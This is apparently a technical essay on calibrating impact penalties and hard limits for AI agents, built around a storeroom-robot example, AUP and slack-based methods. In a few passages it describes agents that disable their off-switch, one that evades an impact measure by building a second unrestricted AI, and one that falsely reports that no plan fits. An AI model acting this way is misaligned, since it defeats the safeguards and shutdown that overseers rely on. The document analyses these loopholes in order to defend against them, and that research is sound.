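This version doesn't need a paperclip device, but every auxiliary reward has to be positive, or the total could be zero or negative. A ratio of 0.1 means the changes in attainable value add up to 10% of the total. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) again lets designers choose between the two denominators.

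The 2019 experiments used the total as the denominator, by default with 30 auxiliary reward functions drawn at random, so they did not test how well a reference action works. They do show that a shared scale can make the effect of λ comparable across gridworlds. In most of them, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal and earns a reward of 1. The agent can attain nothing after that, so the penalty equals the total and the ratio is exactly 1. Its score for finishing is therefore 1 − λ. With λ above 1 it never finished, although the gridworlds differed and the auxiliary goals were random. Without the denominator, the value of λ at which the agent stops finishing would have depended on the goals drawn.

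A ratio of 1 therefore represents the loss of everything, but the ratio can exceed 1 because gains count too. Suppose the agent is about to be shut down, so that inaction leaves a total of only 2, and disabling the off-switch would raise it to 250, giving a ratio of 124. The denominator can also make a serious act look trivial. In the earlier case where the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch, the one-step comparison already gave a change of only 1, from 249 to 250, and dividing by 249 reduces this to 0.004.

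### What each denominator cancels

Proposition 1 in the appendix of the 2019 paper can be used to compare the two denominators. If every auxiliary reward changes from R to cR + b, every penalty is multiplied by c. This includes the penalty of the reference action, so the ratio stays the same when it is the denominator. The total under inaction contains whole Q-values rather than differences between them, so the constant b doesn't cancel out.

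Suppose there is one auxiliary goal and γ is 0.996, the default in the experiments. The agent can attain a value of 100 if it does nothing and 90 if it takes some action. The reference action changes the value by 2.

| Change to the auxiliary reward | Value under inaction | Penalty | Divided by reference penalty | Divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10/2 = 5 | 0.10 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 100/20 = 5 | 0.10 |
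| Increased by 1 on every step | 350 | 10 | 10/2 = 5 | 0.03 |

Adding 1 to every reward adds 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 to the baseline value of the goal. With 30 goals, it would add 7,500 to the total. The action still has the same consequences, but a limit of 0.05 on the second ratio would forbid it in the first two rows and allow it in the third. Anyone who states a limit as a share of the total therefore also has to state where zero lies on the reward scale, and that choice may be arbitrary.

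The constant cancels only if it applies in every state, including the one in which the agent is switched off. If rewards stop at shutdown, an extra 1 per step makes staying on worth up to 250 more. This changes the agent's goal, so no denominator should cancel it.

The second half of the proposition concerns the scale of the main reward, which matters under a penalty but not under a limit. If the designer multiplies the reward by c, they must also multiply λ by c, or the agent's behaviour may change.

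Neither denominator helps if only one of the goals is on a different scale. In the paint-and-closet example, suppose the designer raises the reward for being outside to 10 and leaves the other three rewards at 1. The penalty for painting is still 1/4, but the penalty for entering the closet rises from 1/2 to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. Entering the closet now has eleven times the impact of painting instead of twice, and dividing both penalties by the same denominator doesn't change that ratio.

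| Denominator | Goals | Paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference action (0.5) | Original | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reference action (0.5) | Being outside × 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Total under inaction | Original | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total under inaction | Being outside × 10 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The table assumes that the reference action does not affect the goal of being outside. If it did, the unit would also grow, and painting's score would fall in that version too. With the total as denominator, the score falls either way, here by more than two thirds, because of a change to a goal that painting does not affect.

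To avoid this, a designer has to put the goals' values on a common scale before adding them up. Turner's 2018 version partly does this by requiring every value to lie between 0 and 1, but a goal whose value never exceeds 0.1 still counts only a tenth as much as one that uses the full range. The system in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adds up scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, instead of Q-values. In its coding experiment, all ten overseers rated each proposed change from 1 to 10, and the software converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 before comparing them.

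That system has no denominator because it tunes λ from observed outcomes. If every penalty doubled, halving λ would produce the same choices. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which studies how to build AI systems that accept correction, also uses no reference action. Its AUP term is 0 for the mildest message the agent could send and never falls below −1. Its proof concerns an agent that always picks the mildest truthful message first, so it matters mostly which message has the least impact. A fixed limit must also separate acceptable from unacceptable impact, and nothing adjusts it afterwards if the unit was wrong.

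### A unit that is too large, too small or zero

Suppose the storeroom's reference box is propping up a shelf, so that moving it has eight times the impact of moving an ordinary box. The robot now divides every penalty by a unit eight times too large. The drastic plan scores 40/8 = 5 instead of 40 and passes a limit of 5, even though neither the plan nor the limit has changed.

Taking the smallest of 50 estimates would prevent this if at least one of the 50 boxes was ordinary, but not if all 50 stood against the same shelf. It also makes the unit more likely to be too small. If one box is empty and on wheels, and moving it has a tenth of the usual impact, the careful plan scores 20 instead of 2 and exceeds a limit of 5. Because the agent keeps the smallest unit it has ever calculated, that one box would restrict it permanently. Errors in estimating such a small number add to the problem,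 as a later section explains. The median of the 50 estimates would be less sensitive to outliers in both directions, but it would not guarantee what Turner wanted, a unit no larger than the impact of the mildest of these actions.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this concern in reply to Turner in 2018, arguing that the minimum made it much more likely that the AI could do nothing at all. Turner agreed that this was undesirable, and said the design was mainly meant to rule out bad actions and could probably be relaxed.

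Shah also asked how the agent would know which actions raise the unit. Turner answered that any action that increases the expected penalty of the reference action, however slightly, would count. Shah pointed out that, by default, this might exclude half of all actions, which is a serious restriction if the agent has only a few small actions to choose from. Turner accepted the point. A designer could ignore increases below some tolerance, but an agent could then raise the unit through many small increases, so the total increase would also need a limit.

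If the unit is zero, dividing by it is impossible, so Turner's rule gives every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01 budgets, and the agent stops. Turner also suggested having the agent signal when this happens, so that people can take it offline. The unit would be zero for an imaginary agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe, since it could undo anything it did and no action would change what it could attain. Turner describes this result as trivial and not representative of how the method behaves. An agent that is certain to be shut down before the end of the period, whatever it does, would also stop, because its actions would make no long-term difference to what it can attain.

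The unit can also be zero for a more ordinary reason, which is that the reference action affects none of the tracked goals. In the paint-and-closet example, making a paperclip would leave all four goals as attainable as before, so the unit would be zero and the agent would never paint the square. The example avoids this by setting the unit to 0.5. In theory, Turner's full version avoids the problem because it tracks every goal that a computer could evaluate, including some for which the energy in one paperclip matters. A real system can track only a limited list of goals, so the designer needs a reference action that changes how attainable at least one of them is. For a storeroom robot that tracks only the fire exit and the electrical sockets, moving a box in the far corner would be useless as a reference.

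### More done with each unit

A reference action can stay mild while the agent using it becomes more capable. Turner considered an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware. Since the agent keeps recalculating the unit, Turner expected the scaled penalties and the agent's impact budget to stay roughly the same. But the agent might still make several times as many paperclips by using the budget more efficiently.

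If the measure captures every effect that matters, a storeroom robot that learns to clear twice as many boxes for the same disturbance is a better robot. But the same skill could also help an agent find harmful plans that the measure barely registers, and a limit of five units would then protect less than it did when people approved it.

Dividing by the total value under inaction also makes the same change count for less as an agent becomes more capable, because the agent can attain more even after waiting a step. A change of 10 is 10% of a total of 100 but only 4% of a total of 250. Turner criticized this in 2020, arguing that the last gains in attainable value may be the most worrying. A percentage limit would treat going from 90% to 99% of the maximum as a smaller step than going from 50% to 90%. But an AI might make the larger gain by being more useful to its designers, while the smaller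 one would probably involve taking power away from people.

### When ordinary actions look costly

Shah's main objection was that a reference action may be mild in ways that other useful actions are not. People know the paperclip device and accept it, but almost anything else the agent does might make them slightly more likely to switch the agent off, and a change in the probability of shutdown affects nearly every auxiliary goal. Suppose each goal is worth 1 while the agent is on and 0 once it is off, and sweeping the floor raises the probability of shutdown by one percentage point. The average penalty is then 0.01. If making a paperclip has a penalty of 0.0001, sweeping the floor has a penalty of 100 units.

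Turner's construction makes this mismatch worse. It calculates the unit from a comparison made immediately after the reference action, so that the unit reflects the resources used. For other actions, the agent also makes a long-term comparison and uses the larger of the two penalties. Small shifts in the probability of shutdown can therefore affect an action's penalty without affecting the unit it is divided by.

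Turner thought this might be useful because the more people approve of an action, the less it should change the probability that they shut the agent down. The penalty would therefore steer the agent towards actions that people accept, but Turner was unsure whether this would be helpful or too restrictive. Shah thought approval would cover only part of what people want from an AI. For example, if an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, the agent couldn't prevent the collision, even if it knew people wanted it to.

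This reflected a broader disagreement. Shah doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do useful work. A rule that gave every action a penalty of 1.01 would have met almost all of Turner's requirements for a good measure while making the agent useless. And if the penalty for useful actions is low enough to permit them only because of approval, the measure depends on human values. Turner replied that other problems with impact measures had seemed unsolvable before they were solved, and that two months of work by one person was too little to justify such a general conclusion. Shah acknowledged not having proved the claim, but wanted the designers of any new measure to explain why it did not apply to their work.

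A designer can test the narrower objection before setting a limit by calculating the impact of a range of routine actions that everyone accepts. If sweeping has an impact of 100 units and carrying a box has an impact of 3, the limit will mostly restrict sweeping, and the designer needs a different reference action or a different list of goals.

### The agent's own goal as the yardstick

In 2020 Turner proposed a variant without a reference action or a separate list of goals, out of concern about loopholes. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is for the agent to stay switched on. A very capable agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and holds it back whenever it tries to pursue that goal. Its measured ability to stay on would then stay the same, however much power it gained for its real purpose. Turner therefore used the agent's main reward as the auxiliary goal, so that the agent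 could not become better at one without becoming better at the other.

Let V(s) be the value of the best policy for the main reward from state s onwards. The scaled impact of an action is then

Impact(s, a) = max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

where the two terms in the numerator are expected values. They leave out the reward from the current step, so that the agent can earn reward without penalty as long as this doesn't improve its future prospects. Only increases count, because Turner wanted the agent to be free to choose less ambitious plans. The denominator is the amount the agent would lose by waiting one step. If waiting costs nothing, the agent waits.

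This ratio has none of the scaling problems described above. Multiplying the reward by c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c, a constant added to every reward drops out of both, and there is no second goal whose scale could differ. In a gridworld where the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch, an earlier version of AUP disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, while the new variant did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

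However, the ratio is no longer a good measure of the size of an effect. Suppose a robot earns its reward when the job is done, and waiting only delays the job by one step. Each step of its fastest plan then brings the reward one step closer, a gain almost equal to the loss from waiting one step, so the ratio is about 1 whether the job is moving one box or demolishing the building. Turner intended the penalty to be large whenever the agent follows its best plan closely, even if the absolute change is small. A limit below 1 would therefore restrict how efficiently the agent pursues its goal, but it wouldn't correspond to a number of boxes or paperclips.

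Shah questioned whether the penalty would protect people at all. Designers need an impact measure because the agent's reward may differ from what people want. For the same reason, keeping the agent from getting better at earning its reward may not preserve people's ability to get what they want. Shah thought the argument could work if the penalty kept the agent's power low in general, but doubted it would unless it was strong enough to stop the agent from doing anything.

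Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, described a loophole in the baseline. Turner credits a commenter named Ofer with pointing it out first. An agent could build a second AI to restrict the agent's own options. Once the first agent can only do nothing, its actions are identical to the baseline and its measured impact is zero, while the second AI pursues the goal unrestricted. The agent could even avoid a penalty during construction by programming the second AI to lose one step restraining it if construction finished on time, and to start work at once if construction finished a step late. Building and pausing would then have the same expected value at each point, so the numerator would be zero throughout. Turner largely agreed with the criticism and listed it among the variant's unsolved problems.

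## Keeping the intended task possible

With the unit settled, a limit still has to be high enough for the robot to do its job. Standing still has an impact of 0 and satisfies any limit, but it clears no floor space. The designer therefore has to decide how well the robot must do the task. The lowest workable limit is the smallest impact of any policy that does it that well:

R_min(v) = min { Impact(π) : Value(π) ≥ v }

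where π runs over all policies and v is the required value. The careful, fast and drastic plans for the storeroom have values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and impacts of 2, 5 and 40. If v is 0.6, all three qualify and the careful plan has the least impact, so the lowest workable limit is 2 units. If v is 0.8, it is 5. If v is 0.9, only the drastic plan qualifies, and every limit either forbids the task or lets the robot wreck the room. The designer then has to accept less free floor space or find another plan.

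### Computing the minimum

A real robot has too many policies to list. But if the impact of a run is the sum of the impacts of its steps, we can find the minimum impact by solving a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent optimizes one quantity while keeping another within a bound. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) notes that linear programming solves such problems efficiently.

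The method describes a policy by how often it leads to each action. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later occurrences discounted by γ. If γ is 1 and the robot pushes a certain crate once on half of its runs, x for that push is 0.5. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, used a program of this kind to find the best plan that leaves certain objects alone. With a different objective, it gives the lowest workable limit:

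minimize Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ′ x(s′, a′) = γ · Σ x(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀) for every state s′
- Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) ≥ v
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

Here c is the impact of a step, r is its reward, and T is the probability of the next state. The term δ(s′, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The first constraint ensures that the robot acts in a state only as often as it arrives or starts there, and the second requires the policy to reach the value v. Since the objective and constraints are linear in x, standard software can find the exact minimum or prove that no policy reaches v. Under the resulting policy, the robot takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

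The discount applies to impact as well as reward. At γ = 0.9, wrecking the room after ten steps would count as 14 units instead of 40, so the robot could lower its measured impact by waiting. For a job that always ends, the designer can avoid this by setting γ to 1.

If the storeroom robot makes a single choice among its plans, the x values are simply the probabilities of choosing each one. The program may therefore mix plans, which changes some of the results:

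| Required value | Lowest impact of a single plan | Lowest average impact with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 (careful) | 1 (careful on half of the runs, otherwise nothing) |
| 0.6 | 2 (careful) | 2 (careful) |
| 0.7 | 5 (fast) | 3.5 (careful or fast, half each) |
| 0.8 | 5 (fast) | 5 (fast) |
| 0.9 | 40 (drastic) | 22.5 (fast or drastic, half each) |

The last row shows the danger of limiting only the average impact. A limit of 22.5 would let the robot wreck the room in half of its runs. To limit the impact of each run, the designer can include the impact so far in the state and forbid every state in which that impact exceeds R. Zhang and colleagues set x to 0 for all forbidden states, so the robot never enters them.

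The program needs a variable for every combination of state and action. Ten different boxes on a floor of 100 squares have up to 10²⁰ arrangements, not counting the robot's position. Zhang and colleagues point out that approximate methods can handle larger problems but may not guarantee safety or the best result. If an approximate search finds a plan that does the task, the lowest workable limit is no higher than that plan's impact. But if the search finds no plan under a limit of 3, one may still exist.

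### When the limit rules out the task

Krakovna and colleagues argued against constraints using the example of making an omelette, a task that is possible only under a high limit. If the measure records only whether the starting state is still reachable, every omelette scores 1, the maximum. The limit must therefore be 1 for the robot to make one, but that limit also lets it smash all the eggs and the plates.

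With a graded measure, a limit can permit some damage and forbid more. Suppose a kitchen has six eggs, each either intact or broken, and the recipe needs two. Breaking two eggs rules out three quarters of the 64 possible states, for a relative reachability score of 0.75, while breaking three scores 0.875. A limit of 0.8 would allow the omelette and protect the other four eggs. But the same limit would let the robot break two vases on its way across a room. Under Krakovna and colleagues' penalty, the two tasks differ in their rewards, because the omelette is worth much more than the few seconds saved by walking into a vase. A limit doesn't depend on the reward, so somebody has to set it separately for each kind of task.

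Some measures leave no useful limit for any task. Shah gives the example of a rule that assigns the same high penalty to everything except doing nothing. If that penalty is 2, a limit below 2 forbids every action and a limit of 2 allows them all. Shah thought AUP might also keep an AI from doing anything. Turner replied that nobody had yet named a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue in some low-impact way, and that ruling out certain methods is a different flaw from ruling out the goal. Finding the lowest limit that still allows the task distinguishes the two flaws. If it is below the proposed limit, the agent loses some methods but can still do the task.

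In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the normalized penalty for finishing is exactly 1 and the agent earns 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, it earns 0.33, so finishing is still worthwhile. But a hard limit below 1 would prevent the agent from finishing, even if the task were only to walk to an empty square.

Raising the limit to 1 would remove the protection, because a ratio of 1 represents the loss of everything. The robot would then be allowed to push the crate into the corner. According to Turner and colleagues, designers can seemingly lower λ until the agent behaves effectively, but raising a hard limit in the same way would turn an agent that can't finish into one that is allowed to destroy anything. The problem comes from how the simulation ends, so the designer could instead calculate the auxiliary values as if the robot stayed in the room after finishing.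 Walking to an empty square would then have little impact, while trapping the crate would still count as a loss.

### Exempting effects and asking the user

The most direct remedy is to exempt the changes that the task requires. Zhang and colleagues describe the world as a list of features, such as the position of each box, and divide the features into three groups. A robot may change free features, must not change locked ones, and has not been told whether it may change unknown ones. If the user asks the robot to turn off a switch, the switch and the robot's own position are free because the task requires changing them.

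An exemption for a whole feature can be too broad. If "eggs" is exempt, the robot is allowed to break all six. Zhang and colleagues mention narrower permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance, or opening a door if the robot closes it again before the end. These permissions require much more computation, since in the worst case the number of combinations to check approaches the number of states. Which side effects are necessary also depends on how well the robot must do the task. In the storeroom, the robot has to wreck the room to reach a required value of 1.0, so a rule that exempted all necessary effects would exempt the damage.

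The robot can ask the user about unknown features. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, the quickest way to the switch crosses a clean carpet. The other routes go through a door, and the robot must either move some boxes or go around them. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. To avoid asking tedious questions, it first works out which features could matter. It never asks about one box and one door because no set of answers would make them part of the best plan.

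If the robot may ask only one question, covering a fixed number of features, it chooses by minimax regret. For each possible question, it finds the answers under which asking a different question would have improved the final plan the most. It then picks the question for which this worst-case loss is smallest. In a version of the example where the robot may close the door behind it, a robot using a simpler method asks whether it may open the door and whether it may leave it open. With the minimax method, it asks about the door and the carpet instead, because closing the door takes only one step and permission to leave it open is worth little.

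The 2018 work assumes that the robot already has a safe way to do the task and is looking for a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drop this assumption. A robot could then satisfy every constraint by standing still, so they add a minimum for how often the robot must be in a goal state, which serves the same purpose as the required value v. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has found a safe plan or proved that none exists.

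The order in which the robot asks its questions affects how many it needs. Suppose both routes to the switch cross the same carpet, and then each goes through a different door. The user permits the carpet with probability 0.5 and each door with probability 0.6. If the robot starts with a door because a yes is more likely, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the carpet, it needs 1.7, since a no rules out both routes. Finding the exact best order can be slow. In a simulated office with 14 carpets, it took about 41 seconds of computation per question, while two faster methods came close to the same number of questions.

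Asking the user relies on the user to understand the features and answer correctly. The answers are also yes or no, so a user who would tolerate one dirty footprint but not twenty can't say so unless the model has separate features for them. Where chance plays a role, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the designer can replace the 0 in the constraint with a small upper bound on how often the robot enters the forbidden states.

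### Slack on the task

Other methods are based on how much of the task's value people would give up to reduce side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) calls this amount the slack, δ. The agent first finds the best value it could achieve, V*, and then chooses the plan with the fewest side effects among those with a value of at least V* − δ. In the storeroom, where V* is 1.0, the agent chooses the careful plan if the slack is 0.4 and the fast one if it is 0.2.

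They also calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. The agent solves the task once with all its actions and once without the harmful ones, and the slack is the difference in value. If the task has no solution without the harmful actions, the slack is infinite. This reverses the calculation of the lowest workable limit, which fixes the value and minimizes the impact.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to push a box across a floor where some surfaces are easy to damage. When the robot could avoid all damage, the slack it needed was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. When every route did some damage, the calculation returned infinity, so the researchers used 15% instead. That figure is a convenient starting point, but it comes from easier problems and is not evidence of what users would accept. Feedback that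 rejected every harmful action worked less well when damage was unavoidable, because the robot needed to choose the milder damage and the feedback treated mild and severe damage alike.

The method uses all the slack it has, even if doing so reduces side effects only slightly. In one example, a slack of 25% of the best value leaves an expected side-effect penalty of 3, and a slack of 50% removes it. An agent with the larger slack would give up another 25% of the best value to avoid that penalty, whether or not the user thought it worthwhile.

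Slack can be absolute, such as 0.2 units of value, or relative, such as 20% of the best value. The two are equal in the original storeroom, where the best value is 1.0, but would differ if the designer rescaled the values.

| Change to the values | Best value | Plan under an absolute slack of 0.2 | Plan under a relative slack of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Fast (at least 0.8) | Fast (at least 0.8) |
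| Multiplied by 10 | 10 | Drastic (at least 9.8) | Fast (at least 8) |
| Increased by 5 | 6 | Fast (at least 5.8) | Do nothing (at least 4.8) |

Multiplying the values makes the absolute slack too small, and the robot wrecks the room. Adding a constant makes the relative slack too large, and the robot stands still because doing nothing is now worth 5. A slack equal to 20% of the gap between the best and worst plans would select the fast plan in all three rows, but this slack depends on which bad plans are on the list. If someone added a plan with a value of −9, the gap would grow from 1 to 10 and the slack from 0.2 to 2, and the robot could again do nothing.

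*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a thesis on agents that follow social rules, compares a fixed margin with a percentage of this gap, applying the margin to rule violations instead of the task. In its example, action a causes no violations and earns 10, action c causes 0.2 expected violations and earns 15, and action b causes 1 and earns 20. With a fixed margin of 0.3, the agent chooses c. With a margin of 10% of the gap, which is 0.1, it chooses a. The agent can use the margin again at every decision, so ten choices like c would add up to two expected violations. In a test with a margin of one violation, a simulated taxi took a short cut across a pavement where driving was forbidden.

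The required value can also be a fixed number rather than a slack. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, compare a rule that a trip take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time with a rule that it take at most 30 minutes. If the fastest trip takes 20 minutes, the first rule allows 24 minutes and the second allows 30. If roadworks raise the fastest time to 40 minutes, the first rule allows 48 and no route satisfies the second. A slack therefore always leaves at least one plan, while a fixed requirement can leave none, which shows that the task has become impossible under the limit.

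To guarantee that the total loss stays within a slack δ, Saisubramanian and colleagues' method allows each action to lose at most (1 − γ)δ compared with the best one available. With their γ of 0.95, a total slack of 10 minutes allows a loss of half a minute per step. The method therefore forbids a single turn that loses two minutes, even if the whole trip would stay well within the slack. Tercan and Prabhu note that slacks that satisfy the theory are generally too tight for what users want.

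The more serious weakness is that slack puts no upper limit on harm. In the storeroom, a slack of 0.1 leaves only the drastic plan, so the robot wrecks the room while following the rule. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) likewise call slack unsuitable for safety-critical harm, because it puts the task first, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A designer who wants to protect the task and also limit harm needs both a slack and an impact limit, and together they may rule out every plan.

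### Refusing the task or changing the room

When no plan satisfies the constraints, the agent can refuse the task. If the user forbids changes to both the carpet and the door, the robot in the 2020 work by Zhang and colleagues stops and tells the user that it can't reach the switch safely. It isn't allowed to relax a constraint without the user's permission.

Microsoft has proposed a similar rule for language models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The rule covers more than numerical limits, but if a model found no plan within such a limit,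 the rule would require it to report failure instead of looking for a plan whose side effects the measure doesn't count.

Refusal works best before the robot starts. A robot that discovers halfway through that it can't finish may leave ten boxes in the aisle, which could be worse than either finishing or never starting. Saisubramanian and colleagues also object that an agent that stops is no use to people who want the task done with as little harm as possible. They suggest that if avoiding a rug made a delivery take ten times as long, the user might prefer some dirt on the rug.

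When there are several limits, the designer can rank them instead of giving up the task. Tercan and Prabhu describe a simple search that starts with the most important constraint and adds the others in order until no plan satisfies them all. For the storeroom, the designer might rank "keep the fire exit clear" above "leave the floor unmarked". If the robot can't do both, it keeps the exit clear and marks the floor. The designer can't rely on the limits at the bottom of the ranking, since nobody knows in advance which of them the robot will keep.

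People can also change the surroundings so that a milder plan becomes possible. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' second method, the agent shows a person examples of its planned behaviour, and the person makes small changes, such as moving a table or removing a rug. The agent then plans again, and the person keeps the change only if it reduces side effects and the agent can still do its task within the slack. In the storeroom, someone could lay mats on the floor before the robot drags the boxes out. If the mats reduced the fast plan's impact from 5 to 3, the lowest workable limit for a required value of 0.8 would also fall to 3. This takes human effort and works only where people control the surroundings, which they often don't when an agent acts on other people's computers.

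### Raising the limit to fit the task

The remaining option is to raise the limit until some plan fits. One view is that this defeats the purpose, because a limit that always rises to the lowest workable level never excludes a task, only the plans that do more damage than necessary. If a user demanded a value of 1.0 in the storeroom, the limit would rise to 40 and the agent would wreck the room. Designers want limits partly because they may state tasks wrongly, but here the limit would depend on the wrongly stated task. An agent could also gain more freedom by falsely reporting that no plan fits. A proof from the linear program would guard against this only if the model of the world is accurate.

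The opposite view is that a limit too low to allow the task won't protect anyone for long, because people who need the task done will switch the limit off. They may also have chosen the original number without knowing what the task involved. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 lets the robot carry the boxes out and still rules out the fast, drastic plans. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that users may accept a side effect once they learn it is unavoidable. In Zhang and colleagues' approach, a user who unlocks the carpet gives up protection only for that carpet.

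The first objection rules out automatic increases. It is much weaker if a person sees which effect makes the increase necessary and approves it, and if the limit can't rise above a ceiling that doesn't depend on the task. With a ceiling of 10 units in the storeroom, a user who requires a value of 0.8 can have a limit of 5, but the robot refuses a request for 0.9. The designer can't set that ceiling from the lowest workable limit alone, because that limit depends only on what the task needs. The designer also has to estimate the impact of the outcomes that the limit must prevent.

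## Choosing a limit well below the impact of a catastrophe

In the storeroom, the designer can look up the drastic plan's impact in a table. A real system has no such table, and nobody knows every harmful plan the agent might find. A designer can instead start with an allowance so small that the agent does nothing, then raise it a little at a time until the agent is useful. This works if useful plans have much less impact than catastrophic ones and the steps are small enough.

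### Starting low

Armstrong and Levinstein described a procedure in which designers start with a very large penalty weight and gradually lower it. They feared that the system might suddenly go from doing nothing to causing harm, because nobody knows how fast to lower the weight. A million reductions might change nothing, and the next might skip the useful range.

They also thought there might be no useful range for the limit. Once people notice that the AI has done anything at all, they will talk about it, and this could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. If the measure counts such effects, the AI can only do nothing or have a large impact.

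Ramirez and colleagues analyse a small problem in which the jump is unavoidable: minimize cos x + c · sin x, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and c is the penalty weight. We can think of sin x as the impact and cos x as the part of the task left undone. The best choice is x = 0, with no impact, if c is above 1, and x = π/2, with the maximum impact of 1, if c is below 1. However slowly a designer lowers c, the impact jumps from 0 to 1 as c passes 1. A hard limit of 0.3 on sin x would instead give an impact of exactly 0.3.

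Because of these doubts, Armstrong and Levinstein looked for ways to get large benefits without a larger allowance. In their example, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI works out the x-coordinate and another the y-coordinate, and each acts as if the other were switched off. The laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, so each AI rates its own answer as low-impact, but the two answers together deflect the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can see each other working. It also shows that several AIs can have a large combined impact while each stays within its own limit, which is a weakness of limits in general.

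Turner was more optimistic and proposed N-incrementation, which means starting the 2018 version of AUP with a small budget of N units and slowly increasing it. If the unit is one moved box, the robot in the storeroom stands still at N = 1, 2 and 3 and carries the boxes out at N = 4. It would not wreck the room until N reached 176.

An agent with harmful goals might behave well until it had a large impact budget, but with a small one it could do only limited damage. Nobody knows which new plans the next unit of budget will allow until they try it, so Turner advised raising the budget no further once the system is useful. Turner knew of no way to find a workable and safe level automatically without relying on human values. Turner preferred this gradual increase, called N-incrementation, to a method with no adjustable number, under which people could not tell in advance how much impact the agent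 would accept.

### The buffer in the storeroom

The procedure needs a wide gap between useful and catastrophic plans. Turner, again writing as TurnTrout (2020), worked out how to measure that gap in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* The measure, called the buffer, is the ratio between the R at which the agent first chooses a satisfactory plan and the R at which it first chooses a catastrophic one.

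Under a hard limit, the robot switches to a better plan as soon as R reaches that plan's impact. Under a penalty, it chooses the plan with the highest value − impact/R, so it switches when the extra value is worth the extra impact:

R > (extra impact) / (extra value)

The drastic plan has 35 more units of impact than the fast plan and 0.2 more value, so the robot chooses the drastic plan when R exceeds 35/0.2 = 175.

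| Plan | Value | Impact | R at which a limit first allows it | R at which it wins under a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2/0.6 = 3.33 |
| Fast | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 3/0.2 = 15 |
| Drastic | 1.0 | 40 | 40 | 35/0.2 = 175 |

If the careful plan is good enough, the buffer is 40/2 = 20 under a limit and 175/3.33 = 52.5 under a penalty. If only the fast plan is good enough, the buffers shrink to 8 and 11.7.

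The penalty postpones the drastic plan because of diminishing returns. TurnTrout compares this to choosing between odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route pays $11.25 an hour on average, but choosing it over the lawn earns only $25 more for three more hours, or $8.33 an hour. Similarly, the drastic plan would beat doing nothing once R reaches 40, but by then the robot already has the fast plan, and the drastic plan offers little more.

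The buffer also determines how large the steps can be. If people start too low and multiply R by the same factor each time, they can't skip over the safe range as long as that factor is smaller than the buffer. In the storeroom, doubling R from 1 under a penalty produces the careful plan at 4 and 8, the fast plan from 16 to 128, and the drastic plan at 256.

Lowering the penalty weight λ = 1/R in equal steps is riskier. Lindner and colleagues warn that any fixed step size might take the designer straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Here the careful plan wins when λ falls below 0.3, the fast plan below 0.067 and the drastic plan below 0.0057. A designer who starts at 1 and subtracts 0.1 each time sees the careful plan at 0.2 and 0.1. The next step removes the penalty, so the robot wrecks the room without having tried the fast plan. Halving λ each time (doubling R) avoids this.

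### A guarantee from four numbers

A designer who knew every plan's value and impact could calculate the buffer directly. TurnTrout also derived a test that needs much less information. It assumes that values lie between 0 and 1, and it guarantees a buffer of at least 1 + α if

(least impact of any catastrophe) / (greatest impact of a satisfactory plan) ≥ (1 + α) / (spread in value of the satisfactory plans)

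The second impact figure excludes any plan if a better one has the same or lower impact. The α expresses the size of the buffer, so α = 1 means that a catastrophe needs at least twice the R of a satisfactory plan. It is unrelated to the α in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which is the share of bad outcomes that a user will accept.

In the storeroom, the drastic plan has 40/5 = 8 times the impact of the fast plan, and the satisfactory plans range in value from 0.6 to 0.8, a spread of 0.2. The test therefore guarantees a buffer of only 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, although the actual buffer is 52.5.

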